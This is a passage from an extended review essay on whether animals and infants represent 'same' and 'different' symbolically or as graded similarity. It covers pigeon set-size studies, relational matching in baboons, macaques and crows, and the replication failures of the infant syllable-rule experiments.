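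With eight pictures, memorising the pairs is practical. In 3,500 trials, an animal sees each of the 8 same pairs about 220 times and each of the 56 different pairs about 30 times. With 128 pictures there are 16,384 possible pairs, and with 1,024 there are more than a million.

*Generalization hypothesis of abstract-concept learning* (2007) examines the related idea that animals learn the training pairs and that a larger set gives them more pairs to generalise from. Wright and Kelly report that monkeys and pigeons needed fewer trials to learn each enlarged set than they had needed for the first eight pictures. This is strong evidence against pair-by-pair learning, which should require more training as the set grows. It does not count against a graded comparison between the two pictures in a pair, which should need little adjustment once the animal has learned to compare enough features.

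Variety also improves pigeons' transfer when the task involves no relation. *Mechanisms of object recognition* reviews experiments in which pigeons learned to sort photographs of objects into categories. Training with more examples slowed their learning but improved their transfer to new images. The set-size function may therefore reflect something general about how animals learn from examples rather than an emerging rule.

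The best evidence for memorising comes from changing the size of the first training set. Pigeons that had mastered the same number of pictures transferred differently depending on how many they started with, so transfer doesn't depend only on the variety of the current set. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues started three groups with 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The 32-picture group learned as quickly as earlier pigeons had learned eight pictures, and transferred better than those pigeons did when they reached 32. A conference report, *Training with Different Initial Set Sizes and Same/Different Concept Learning in Pigeons*, adds that pigeons that started with 64 pictures did better at that size than pigeons that started with 32. All the groups ended at about 80% on new pictures.

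Starting with a small set apparently gives pigeons a habit that later training has to overcome. The nutcracker study suggests that this carryover may have inflated the pigeons' figure of 256 pictures, so pigeons may need no more variety than monkeys do. The graded account can also explain the carryover if early training sets how much weight each feature gets and later pictures change those weights slowly. However, the number of training pictures alone cannot explain the carryover.

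Matching-to-sample experiments provide more direct evidence of memorising. *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure* (Gjinaj, Dadda and Miletto Petrazzini, 2025) describes a study in which pigeons trained with two pictures learned the task in about 1,200 trials, while pigeons trained with 152 pictures needed about 27,000. Only the pigeons trained with 152 pictures transferred to new pictures.

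In *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample*, Wright tested what the unsuccessful birds had learned. Three pictures can make 12 matching displays, because each of the three samples can appear with either of two wrong choices, and the correct choice can be in either of two positions. Wright trained pigeons on six of these displays and tested them on the other six. A bird that had learned "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck" should succeed on the untrained displays, since they contain the same three pictures. Birds that had pecked the sample once or not at all failed because they had learned each display as a whole pattern. Birds that had to peck the sample 20 times succeeded, and they also matched entirely new pictures as accurately as the training pictures.

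All these birds trained with the same number of pictures, so the extra pecks must have changed how they solved the task. But variety still mattered. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe pigeons that pecked the sample 20 times but had only two training stimuli, which make four displays. These pigeons did not transfer, while pigeons with three training stimuli transferred about as well as monkeys.

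In Katz and Wright's same-different task, pigeons also pecked the upper picture 20 times, but they showed no transfer after training with eight pictures. The difference fits the earlier point that a learner can match by recognising the sample, without classifying the relation between two items.

### Transfer from a few items

Some animals generalise after training with very few items, although the experiments tested very different things. Early pigeon studies by Thomas Zentall and a colleague used matching-to-sample. As Blaisdell and Cook describe them, the pigeons learned to choose either the matching colour or the odd one, and then learned a second task with blue and yellow. Birds that kept the same type of task learned the new colours faster than birds that switched to the opposite type.

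Colombo and Scarf object that the first task used red and green, and that pigeons tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green, so a pigeon could have transferred its habits with particular colours. A later experiment avoided this problem by moving the birds from shapes to colours. Colombo and Scarf reply that pigeons learn to match red and green quickly anyway. This objection is weaker when the birds are compared with pigeons that switched tasks, because those pigeons had to learn the same colours.

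Zentall (2021), in *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans*, notes that pigeons are wary of anything new, so a drop in accuracy with new items may partly reflect fear. A test he describes avoids this problem by using only familiar colours in new combinations. Pigeons learned to choose either the colour that matched the sample or the one that didn't. The experimenters then replaced one of the two choices with another of the four training colours. Replacing the matching colour sharply reduced accuracy in both groups, while replacing the non-matching colour had little effect. Even the birds trained to choose the non-matching colour had apparently been finding the match and avoiding it. These pigeons were therefore responding to the matching relation after training with four colours, although the test does not show how far they could extend it.

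Honeybees transferred between kinds of stimuli that differ more. In experiments that Gjinaj and colleagues summarise, bees learned to match blue and yellow and then correctly matched black-and-white gratings, which they had never seen in training. Bees trained on gratings also transferred to colours. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* models how an insect brain could do this. Some cells in the model respond more weakly to a repeated stimulus, and the model learns to use the strength of the response to choose. Because repetition weakens the response to colours and gratings alike, two training stimuli can be enough for transfer. The signal is continuous, and because it fades quickly, the model, like bees, can match only after short delays.

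The smallest training set was a single pair of objects. Wright and Kelly describe an imprinting experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik in which newly hatched ducklings spent 25 minutes with two moving objects, which were identical for one group and different for the other. After 30 minutes in darkness, the ducklings preferred to follow a new pair of objects that had the same relation as the first pair. They had received no food for correct choices and had seen only one example, so they must have been able to register the relation before the experiment began, whatever form their representation took. However, imprinting is a specialised kind of learning, and it is unclear whether ducks could use this ability in an ordinary same-different task.

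Evidence from fish is more limited. Gjinaj and colleagues trained three groups of ten guppies to match two colours, two shapes or twelve shapes. Over 240 trials each, the groups averaged 57%, 58% and 62% correct, and 20 of the 30 fish were individually above chance. The twelve-shape group did reliably better than the colour group but not the two-shape group, so the results give little support to their suggestion that more items improved generalisation. The researchers did not test the fish with new items and do not claim that the guppies learned a same-different concept.

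*Cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus perform above chance in a "matching-to-sample" experiment*, by contrast, used 400 shapes and showed each only once, so the fish could not have memorised the answers. According to Gjinaj and colleagues, the wrasse performed above chance within 200 trials. They add that this study also lacked a separate transfer test and that the fish may have used features the shapes had in common. Still, every trial was to some extent a test with new items.

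Experiments with songbirds show more clearly where transfer stops. Hoeschele, Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees (Poecile atricapillus)*, trained six chickadees with 12 notes, each with its own pitch and timbre. A "same" sequence repeated one note 12 times, and a "different" sequence included all 12 notes. The birds got food for visiting a feeder after "different" sequences. All six learned to tell the two kinds apart within 1,500 trials, and reordering the notes did not affect their performance.

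The chickadees also transferred to new timbres and to new pitches within the two ranges used in training. They did not transfer to pitches in the octave between those ranges, or to complex sounds such as a car horn and typing. After training with these complex sounds, they transferred to a different set that included a bark and a door slam. Each sequence contained many sounds, so the birds may have been judging variety. But the new sequences had the same entropy as the training sequences, so entropy does not explain why the birds transferred to some and not others. The pattern fits the idea that the range of sounds the birds could compare depended on the sounds used in training. Wariness probably contributed too, since the birds visited the feeder much less often after any new sounds.

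Song, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus-dependent emergence of understanding the 'same–different' concept in budgerigars*, varied the type of training item while keeping the number constant. Two groups of ten budgerigars learned to choose a same pair over a different pair, with eight sets of stimuli for each group. The figures in a different pair differed in size for one group and in colour for the other. All ten colour-trained birds learned the task, but only five of the size-trained birds did. Those five then transferred to new sizes and also, as a group, to shapes, geometric types, numbers of dots and colours. The colour-trained birds averaged 67% with new colours, and seven were individually above chance, but only one was above chance in all five tests.

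The kind of variation in training can therefore matter as much as the number of items. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the five size-trained birds had passed a task that the other half of their group failed, so they may have been unusually able.

The budgerigars' choices in the shape test are more informative. In this test, the two figures in a "same" pair had the same shape but different sizes, such as a large and a small lightning bolt, while those in a "different" pair differed in both shape and size. A difference in size had marked the wrong choice in training. Because neither pair had identical figures, a bird following the rule "choose the identical pair" would have had no correct option. The budgerigars chose the pair whose figures were more alike, which is easier to explain if they were comparing degrees of similarity.

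## Can crows, baboons and apes match one relation to another?

The budgerigars only had to choose the pair whose items looked more alike. In relational matching, the correct pair shows the same relation as a sample pair but shares no items with it. After AA, BB is right and CD is wrong, but after EF the reverse is true, so always choosing the more uniform pair works on only half the trials.

Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, explain why many researchers treat success at matching relations as a sign of symbolic thought. In ordinary matching-to-sample, an animal can succeed by remembering the sample and looking for it again. When the task is to match relations, this works only if the animal remembers the relation. After seeing AA, it must store something that means "same" and then find it again in BB, which looks quite different. Kroupin and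 Carey argue that what it stores has to be a mental symbol, like the word "same" in a person's vocabulary.

The argument does establish that the animal needs a summary of each pair that leaves out the items. But the summary could also be a quantity. In the threshold model from the first section, d(x, y) is the learner's measure of how much two items differ. An animal could work out d for a sample pair (a, b) and then choose the pair (x, y) with the smallest value of

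|d(a, b) − d(x, y)|

Suppose the items in the sample differ by 4, and those in the two choice pairs differ by 0 and 5. An animal that matches pairs by how much their items differ correctly chooses the second pair, since 4 is closer to 5 than to 0. If the sample items differ by only 2, it wrongly chooses the identical pair. An animal that labels each pair "same" or "different" should not make this mistake, as long as it notices that the sample items differ. Both accounts can therefore explain correct choices, but they predict different errors.

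### Chimpanzees with and without tokens

Sarah, the chimpanzee that Premack taught to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different", matched relations with 100% accuracy. Gentner and colleagues report that four other chimpanzees with a similar upbringing but no tokens were still at chance after 15 sessions of 12 trials, even with correction. They also describe an experiment by Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) with five chimpanzees, including Sarah. The four that had learned tokens for same and different pairs reached the criterion of 75% correct within 32 to 96 trials. The fifth, which had not learned tokens, did not reach it within 128 trials.

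Gentner and colleagues take this as evidence that symbols help chimpanzees represent relations. But the 1997 comparison is weak because it depends on one animal that had only 32 more trials than the slowest successful one. Learning the tokens also gave the other four practice in sorting pairs by their relation, and that practice may have mattered more than the tokens. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, also cite gorillas and orangutans that matched relations without any symbol training.

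Chimpanzees without tokens do notice relations. In another experiment that Gentner and colleagues describe, infant chimpanzees played with two toys that were either identical or different, and then received a new pair. They spent longer with the new pair if it showed the other relation. The same animals failed relational matching, so noticing a relation is evidently not enough to match by it.

### Arrays and the argument from variability

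Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001), in *Discriminating the relation between relations*, gave two baboons an easier version with 16 pictures in each display. The baboons learned to choose the display with the same relation as the sample, and still did so when the sample contained new pictures. The experimenters then reduced the number of pictures. According to Truppa and colleagues, the baboons still succeeded with 12 and 8 pictures, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 4 and reached chance with 2.

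We would expect this if the baboons were matching entropy. Variety is a single property of a display, so an animal can match two varied displays much as it would match two bright ones. Pigeons have also learned to match 16-icon arrays. But the baboons' failure with small displays doesn't show that they couldn't learn the harder task, because they had only 928 trials with displays of 2 and 4 pictures.

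In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) place such results in a broader argument that human minds come far closer than those of other animals to a physical symbol system, which stores discrete symbols and combines them by rules. They argue that only humans can reinterpret the relations they perceive as abstract structures in which different things can fill the same roles. If so, an animal that succeeds at relational matching must be using something simpler, and the obvious candidate is variability between the items. This explanation applies to pairs as well as arrays, since two identical items have no variability and two different items have some.

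The proposed mechanism is nearly the same as the graded procedure above. Penn and colleagues use it to explain how an animal could succeed without a concept of sameness, whereas Carstensen and Frank propose that graded representations may support abstract thought. Evidence that animals match degrees of variability would therefore support the graded account of animals, but it wouldn't show whether human concepts work the same way.

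Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tested the argument with eight baboons and eight people. Both learned to match displays of four shapes, pairing AAAA with BBBB rather than CDEF. The experimenters then showed samples that mixed matching and differing shapes, but kept the two choices all same or all different. Entropy is 0 bits for AAAA, 0.81 for AAAB, 1 for AABB, 1.5 for AABC and 2 for ABCD. A learner that matched by entropy should choose "same" for AAAB and be undecided about AABB. Both species chose "different" more often than chance for all three mixtures, and the patterns for baboons and people correlated at 0.998.

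Flemming and colleagues conclude that the baboons judged relations categorically, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they were responding to entropy. All the baboons had recently been matching pairs. A pair of different shapes has 1 bit of entropy, so that task had taught them to treat 1 bit as "different". A baboon with a threshold halfway between identical and different pairs, at 0.5 bits, would also call AAAB "different". The prediction that AABB should leave a baboon undecided depends on it having learned only from the four-shape displays.

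The responses were not all-or-none either. The baboons chose "different" reliably more often for AABC than for AABB, and they were at chance when the odd shape in a mostly identical display came first or last. The published statistics imply that the people chose "different" for about 60% of AAAB displays, 72% of AABB displays and 82% of AABC displays, if the three mixtures appeared equally often. This gradual rise is hard to explain by a strict rule in either species, though occasional failures to notice the odd shape could account for part of it.

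### Baboons, capuchins and macaques with pairs

In *Relational Matching in Baboons (Papio papio) With Reduced Grouping Requirements*, Fagot and Parron (2010) made pairs easier to group by joining two patches of colour into one item. Six baboons learned to match these items by whether the two colours were the same. Their accuracy fell sharply when the patches were moved apart, which suggests that they had been treating each item as a single pattern.

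Baboons needed far more training with separate shapes. In Fagot and Thompson's *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons* (2011), 6 of 29 baboons learned the task, and 5 of these transferred it to new pairs. According to Gentner and colleagues, the six needed 15,400 to 32,100 trials to reach 80% correct. In a further task, five baboons learned to choose the pair with the matching relation even when the wrong pair shared a shape with the sample, so they cannot simply have been looking for a familiar shape.

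The successful baboons relearned the tasks a year later. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* that one baboon needed 3,900 trials, down from 17,900, and another needed 1,700, down from 15,400. They had clearly retained something, but 1,700 trials is a lot for an animal that only has to reapply a rule it already knows, unless it had forgotten which rule earned food.

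Truppa and colleagues trained five capuchins that already knew ordinary matching-to-sample. They began with sets of only four pairs, two same and two different. Three capuchins learned the first set, after 4,839, 9,908 and 20,170 trials, and the experimenters stopped training the other two after about 15,000 trials each. None of the three reached 80% with a second set within the 192 trials allowed for immediate transfer. Two of them were trained on five more sets and had to learn each one separately, as if memorising the answers.

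The researchers then switched to 288 different displays. With two icons in each display, all five capuchins scored about 49% over 9,600 trials. With four icons, four of them were still near 50% after another 9,600 trials. The fifth, a female called Roberta, had begun to change her pattern of errors, so the researchers continued her training. She reached about 70% correct after 21,888 trials. Her scores in four transfer tests were as follows:

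| Display | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Familiar 4-icon displays, upside down | 74.0% |
| New 4-icon displays | 65.6% |
| 2-icon displays | 67.7% |
| 16-icon displays | 66.7% |

The similar scores for 2 and 16 icons are evidence against a simple entropy strategy, which should have made the 16-icon displays much easier. But each test had only 96 trials, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for the larger displays.

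Roberta's learning was also uneven. She first did well on same trials and badly on different ones, then the reverse, and finally did fairly well on both. Truppa and colleagues suggest that she was testing hypotheses. Her record looks more like a switch between preferences than steady improvement at one comparison, but her final score of 70% is well below what a reliable rule would produce.

Rhesus macaques have done worse still. Gentner and colleagues describe macaques that had learned a same-different task but remained at chance in relational matching after more than 10,000 trials. In *An Analogical Paradox for Nonhuman Primates*, Flemming (2010) temporarily improved macaques' relational matching by making the outcome of a correct choice depend on the relation.

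Smith, Flemming and colleagues (2013), in *Fading perceptual resemblance*, tried to lead six macaques from matching by appearance to matching by relation. The items were irregular polygons with nine corners. At first the correct pair looked almost exactly like the sample, so a monkey could choose correctly by resemblance alone. As the monkey succeeded, the computer shifted the corners further, reducing the resemblance on a scale from 90 to 0. The relation still identified the correct pair at every step.

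The macaques did well while the resemblance was strong but fell to chance when it became weak. None learned to match by the relation alone, even after more than 260,000 trials. People in the same task were 99% correct overall. The resemblance becomes too faint for people to use somewhere between levels 69 and 50, so they must have switched to matching by the relation by then, with hardly any errors.

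This is strong evidence that macaques do not readily start using the relation when another cue fails, but weaker evidence that they cannot represent it. Early in training, the monkeys earned food for matching by appearance, which may have strengthened the habit they later had to abandon.

### The crows and the parrots

In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues first taught two hooded crows ordinary matching with colours, shapes and numbers of items. A sample card lay between two cups, each covered by another card, and the crow found mealworms under the matching card. The birds then matched items by size, which they had not been trained to do.

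Next, the experimenters put pairs on the cards. In each session of 48 trials, 36 were identity trials, in which one choice matched the sample both physically and in its relation. The other 12 were relational trials, in which only the relation matched. For example, if the sample was two circles of equal size, the correct choice was two squares of equal size rather than a large and a small square. Both cups contained food on relational trials, so the outcome could not teach the crows which choice was correct. The crows had eight sessions each with pairs that differed in size, shape and colour:

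| Pairs | Crow 1, identity | Crow 1, relational | Crow 2, identity | Crow 2, relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 79.5% | 72.9% | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| Shape | 70.8% | 74.0% | 71.2% | 77.1% |
| Color | 76.0% | 61.5% | 78.8% | 71.9% |

Learning from the identity trials, where the crows got food for choices that also matched on the relation, can explain little of their success, because it came so early. In the first session with size, one crow was right on 9 of 12 relational trials and the other on 11. Two crows that were guessing would get at least 20 of the 24 right less than once in a thousand times. Neither crow improved reliably over the later sessions.

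Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues (2015), in *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, found the same result in parrots that also had no training in relational matching. The crow and parrot experiments come from the same Moscow laboratory and used only two birds of each kind, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

### What the crows may have matched

Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, raise three objections to the crow study. The crows may have heard or smelled the mealworms, repeating trials may have favoured correct responses, and the experimenters reported no check on how reliably they scored the choices. The objection about sound and smell fails for relational trials because both cups contained mealworms. The objection about repeated trials is also weak, since the experimenters repeated a trial only when the crow made no choice,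 not when it chose wrongly. The lack of a scoring check is a real gap because a person ran the experiment by hand.

Jennifer Vonk raises a more serious objection, which Dymond and Stewart also discuss. A crow might see each pair as one pattern and match a simple feature of it, such as whether it contains one colour or two. In the size test, the larger shape in a pair of different sizes was always on the left, which made the pattern more regular. Smirnova and colleagues changed the layout for the shape and colour tests and used new combinations on every trial, so the crows cannot have memorised particular patterns in those tests. They could still have matched pairs by whether they contained one kind of item or two, especially as they had already learned to match cards by number.

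Matching the number of kinds still involves a relation, because the crow must tell whether the two items in a pair are of one kind or two, but it doesn't require a symbol for sameness that the crow could use elsewhere. The crow could also match pairs by how much their items differ. Every same pair was identical on the dimension being tested, and in the size test every different pair combined a large shape with a small one. A crow that chose the pair whose size difference was closest to the sample pair's could therefore have been right on every size trial.

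The four shapes and four colours offered more varied differences, so a crow matching degrees of difference would be less certain to succeed. But overall accuracy cannot show whether the crows matched degrees of difference or the labels "same" and "different". A better test would use a sample whose items barely differ and offer a choice between an identical pair and a very different one. The experimenter would first have to confirm that the crow can see the small difference. A crow that matches degrees should often choose the identical pair, while a crow that matches labels should choose the different one.

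The possibility of degree matching also weakens a philosophical argument for animal concepts. Nelson's *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities* argues that crows and amazons are aware of abstract relations because they succeed at relational matching, which an animal cannot solve merely by forming picture-like representations of things. This argument holds only if animals cannot solve the task by comparing a perceptible property of whole pairs. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* (2022) makes the same criticism of matching tasks and uses a spatial mapping task instead.

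Dymond and Stewart add that even a perfect relational match would fall short of human analogy. A child who hears that Mr. X is taller than Mr. Y can infer from the words alone, without seeing either man, that Mr. Y is shorter. In a 1982 experiment they describe, rhesus monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children learned to choose certain colours when shown lines at certain angles. Only the children could then choose the right line when shown a colour. The result is relevant to whether animals use symbols as people do, but failing to reverse a learned pairing doesn't show that an animal lacks a discrete representation of sameness.

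### Fast crows, slow baboons and animals that fail

The crows succeeded in their first session and the baboons needed at least 15,400 trials, but these figures are not directly comparable because the crows had already completed a varied course of ordinary matching. Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues (2021) argue in *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?* that this variety gave the birds an abstract sameness rule that they could then apply to pairs. If so, much of the learning took place before the relational test. The graded account can also explain the benefit of earlier training, since varied training should make a comparison more general. A network pretrained on simple equality can also benefit in a later relational task.

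Kroupin and Carey think the earlier training may have changed only what the birds paid attention to, as number and size matching apparently did for the four-year-olds in the first section. Adults, who already have the concepts, also made more relational choices after eight trials of matching by number or size, but not after matching by identity or colour. The crows' training included number, so this explanation is plausible for them too. An experimenter could test the two explanations by training some crows only on number and others on an equally long and varied course without number.

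Ordinary matching is evidently not enough, since the capuchins had learned it and still struggled. Their training may have been less varied than the crows', or capuchins may find relations harder to use. The samples are too small to rank the species. Even if only half of all crows could do the task, two randomly chosen crows would both succeed a quarter of the time.

Large differences within a species are a problem for any account that says a whole species either has the symbol or lacks it. Six baboons learned the task and 23 did not. Penn and colleagues can answer that the six used variability. But then variability can't be a simple cue that any animal with good eyesight will find, and they must explain why the other 23 missed it. Defenders of symbols can attribute the split to differences in memory, attention or inclination. The graded account allows for the same differences, as well as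 differences in how precisely individuals make comparisons, but it doesn't predict which animals will succeed.

A crow that needed several noisy comparisons to match relations, but only one to match identical pairs, should usually do worse on relational trials. Crow 1 was reliably less accurate on relational trials overall, mainly because of colour, while crow 2 showed no reliable difference. For shape, both crows scored slightly higher on relational trials than on identity trials. A crow that applied a rule on half the trials of either kind and guessed on the rest would score 75% on both, which is close to most of the figures. But crow 1 scored only 61.5% on relational colour trials, and simple guessing doesn't explain why colour would be harder than shape. Crow 2's similar scores on both kinds of trial don't prove that it had a rule, either. It could have relied on the relation between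 the items on identity trials too, and a graded comparison would then produce similar errors on both.

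## What do infants represent when they notice a repetition?

The crows' quick success was hard to interpret because they had already been trained at length on matching. Infants have had no such training before an experiment, which usually lasts only minutes. If they generalise a repetition to new items, they must be using an ability they already have or one they can develop very quickly.

### Two minutes of syllables

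In the 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, 16 seven-month-olds each sat on a parent's lap in a booth with a light on either side. A speech synthesiser played 16 three-syllable strings, three times each, over about two minutes. Some infants heard strings of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB strings, such as "ga ti ti".

In the test, one of the side lights flashed. Once the infant turned towards it, a speaker behind the light repeated a single string until 15 seconds had passed or the infant had looked away for two seconds. All the test syllables were new. "Wo fe wo", for example, followed the familiar pattern for infants who had heard ABA but not for those who had heard ABB. On average, the infants looked for 6.3 seconds when a string followed the familiar pattern and 9.0 seconds when it did not.

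Two further experiments addressed simpler explanations. In the first experiment, the consonants in some training strings went voiced, unvoiced, voiced, as did those in the ABA test strings, so an infant could have learned that sequence of sounds instead of the pattern of repetition. The second experiment used syllables that made this impossible. Infants in both experiments could still have succeeded just by listening for a doubled syllable, which ABB has and ABA lacks, so the third experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both have one.

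| Experiment | Patterns | Familiar pattern | Unfamiliar pattern | Looked longer at unfamiliar | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, new syllables | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

Visser, Geambasu and colleagues report the effect sizes in *ManyBabies 3*, their plan for a large replication. The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

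Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants extract algebra-like rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They accepted that infants also track how often one syllable follows another, but those statistics could not help the infants here because none of the test syllables had occurred in training. The researchers also cited the result as evidence against the neural networks popular at the time.

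The infants may not have needed a rule about all three positions. In the third experiment, they could have succeeded by noticing whether the repetition came at the start or the end of the string. Marcus and colleagues noted that an infant could succeed by listening only to the last two syllables, but argued that such an infant would have failed an earlier experiment on finding words in continuous speech. That argument is weak because infants can listen differently in different tasks.

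A computer model by Kuehne, Gentner and Forbus reproduced the infants' preference without variables. According to *Prelinguistic Relational Concepts* (Ferry, Hespos and Gentner, 2015), the model coded each syllable as 12 sound features and compared each string with a running generalisation of the earlier strings. It then rated a new string with the familiar pattern as more similar to that generalisation than a string with the other pattern. Some features of the original syllables remained in the generalisation every time, so it was never fully abstract. However, a separate part of the model had already marked the repetitions within each string. The model offers a possible explanation of how infants extend a pattern of repetition to new syllables, but it doesn't explain how they detect a repetition.

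### What newborns detect

Judit Gervain and colleagues looked for the same ability in newborns using near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain by shining light through the skull. Newborns' brains responded differently to ABB strings, such as "mu ba ba", than to ABC strings, such as "mu ba ge", where no syllable repeats. Visser and colleagues add that the newborns did not distinguish ABA from ABC. A later study by Gervain, Berent and Werker found that newborns also register where in a string the repetition falls.

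Newborns fail with ABA, even though a rule that the third item equals the first is no more complicated than a rule that it equals the second. But to detect the repetition in ABA, they have to remember the first syllable while hearing another one. A fading memory trace would make immediate repetitions easier to detect, much as the model of the bee brain could match only after short delays. The failure shows that newborns' sensitivity to sameness is limited, but it doesn't rule out a symbol, because forgetting the first syllable would also keep a newborn from applying a symbolic rule.

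Older infants' success also depends on the items. Visser and colleagues describe an experiment with sequences of abstract shapes. Eight-month-olds learned only ABB, and 11-month-olds learned ABB and AAB but not ABA. But seven-month-olds learned both ABA and ABB when the items were pictures of dogs and cats.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments have produced a much weaker effect than the original ones. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2018) is a meta-analysis of the available evidence, and its public dataset, *Abstract rule learning*, contains 95 experiments from 20 papers, with 1,111 infants. Visser and colleagues give the average effect as g = 0.25, which is less than a third of the effect in two of the three original experiments and about a third in the other. An experiment with 16 infants would detect an effect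 of that size only about 15% of the time. Results ranged from strong preferences for the unfamiliar pattern to strong preferences for the familiar one.

The true average may be smaller still, because Rabagliati and colleagues found signs that researchers had left unsuccessful experiments unpublished. LouAnn Gerken mentioned only in a footnote that she had tried the AAB and ABB patterns with seven-month-olds and found no learning, so she moved to nine-month-olds and a different pair of patterns. The older infants learned ABA from four strings with entirely different syllables, but not from four strings that all had "di" in the middle. As with the pigeons, variety in training affected how far the infants generalised.

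In the closest replication, *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) repeated the second experiment with 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories, using the original recordings. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds at strings with the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds at strings with the unfamiliar one. In the main statistical model, the plausible range for the difference ran from −0.69 to 0.84 seconds, well below the original difference of 1.75 seconds.

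Geambașu and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor and found that the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. This is only moderate evidence, so it doesn't justify their stronger claim that the infants were unable to learn the rule. One laboratory failed to randomise the test strings, and another lost the last three trials for ten infants. The syllables were also synthetic English, which may have sounded strange to Dutch infants and distracted them from the pattern.

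*ManyBabies 3* (2025), the much larger replication, avoided the language problem by using syllables that sound natural in many languages. It tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories and found no significant difference in looking time and strong evidence for no effect. Age, hearing more than one language, and the method of measuring looking made no significant difference. Only one of the 31 samples showed evidence of learning, which is about what chance would produce if each test had a 5% risk of a false positive.

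Given these results, the syllable experiment is no longer good evidence that seven-month-olds learn algebraic rules within two minutes. Infants may still be sensitive to repetition, since they can notice a change of pattern without looking longer at it. Researchers have other ways to find out what infants noticed.

### Learning "same" without "different"

One alternative is to teach infants that a relation predicts where something will appear. In *Infants learn a rule predicated on the relation same*, Hochmann, Carey and Mehler (2018) showed 18 seven-month-olds two coloured shapes, one after the other. If the shapes were identical, a toy then appeared in a square on one side of the screen. If they differed in both shape and colour, it appeared on the other side. After 32 such trials, the researchers ran eight with new shapes and colours and no toy, and recorded where the infants looked first.

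After identical shapes, 68% of first looks were to the correct side, which was close to statistical significance, and the infants' total looking time to that side was reliably above chance. After different shapes, 44% of first looks were correct, which did not differ reliably from chance. Twelve-month-olds gave similar results in a second experiment, in which "same" pairs had the same shape but different colours. Their first looks were correct on 69% of "same" trials and 48% of "different" trials.

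Success on one kind of trial and failure on the other does not establish a difference between them, and performance on the two kinds did not differ reliably in either experiment. Hochmann and colleagues therefore combined their data with data from four similar experiments with speech, for a total of 135 infants. The difference was then clear, with 71% on "same" trials against about 44% on the others. They left out an experiment in which infants had learned nothing, so 71% is probably too high. But the omission is less likely to explain why performance was better on "same" trials in all six groups.

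The infants could tell the two kinds of pair apart, since otherwise they would have looked to the same side after both. They had apparently learned "if same, look left" (or right) without learning where to look after a different pair. Adults would find the second half of the rule obvious, because for them "different" means "not same". Hochmann and colleagues suggest that infants may have no representation of difference, or may have one that is more complex and harder to use because it involves negation.

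The second explanation is plausible because infants had only 16 trials with each relation and had to learn two rules at once. In a similar task with two patterns of repetition, infants learned where the toy appeared after XXY but not after XYX. When XYX competed with XYZ, which has no repetition, they learned the rule for XYX. Infants evidently tend to learn the easier of two rules, so failing to learn a rule doesn't prove that they can't represent the pattern behind it. Visser and colleagues add that 12-month-olds growing up with two languages learned two such patterns together, while those growing up with one language learned only the pattern with an immediate repetition.

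### Sameness in a procedure

Hochmann, Mody and Carey found a similar preference for "same" in matching tasks. They showed 14-month-olds a sample card between two others, one of which matched it. The matching card then spun and made a noise for one group of infants, and the non-matching card did so for the other group. With nine pairs of symbols, memorising the answers would have required 18 separate associations. Infants in both groups learned to look at the correct card before it moved, though those in the non-matching group took longer.

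The researchers then tested both groups with new symbols while giving them only part of the information. When infants in the matching group could see that one side card matched the sample, they looked at it. Infants in the non-matching group had learned to avoid the match rather than to find something different. They looked away from a card that matched the sample, towards the card they knew nothing about, but when they could see a side card that differed from the sample, which was the correct choice, they looked at it no more often than chance.

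Hochmann and colleagues explain both kinds of success with the matching procedure from the first section. The infant holds the sample, x, in memory and looks at x if it appears again. In the non-matching task, the infant avoids x instead. On this account, the infant registers sameness only by recognising x.

This procedure is compatible with a graded representation, because recognition can be stronger or weaker. It also helps explain the asymmetry. A learner that relies on recognition has a signal to respond to when an item returns, but only the absence of that signal when a new item appears, which may be harder to connect with a place or an action. Under the threshold model from the first section, we might instead expect a learner to master "same" and "different" equally well, because they are two sides of one boundary.

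The toy experiments require more of the infant than the matching procedure does, because the infant has to look at an empty square, not at the repeated item. The infant must therefore be able to use the result of the comparison to guide some other action. Hochmann and colleagues take this as clear evidence for some kind of symbolic representation of "same". That conclusion goes too far if "symbolic" means discrete, because an infant could learn to look left whenever the second shape feels familiar enough. The experiment with 12-month-olds allows this explanation too, because the "same" pairs, which differed only in colour, were more alike than the "different" pairs, which differed in both shape and colour.

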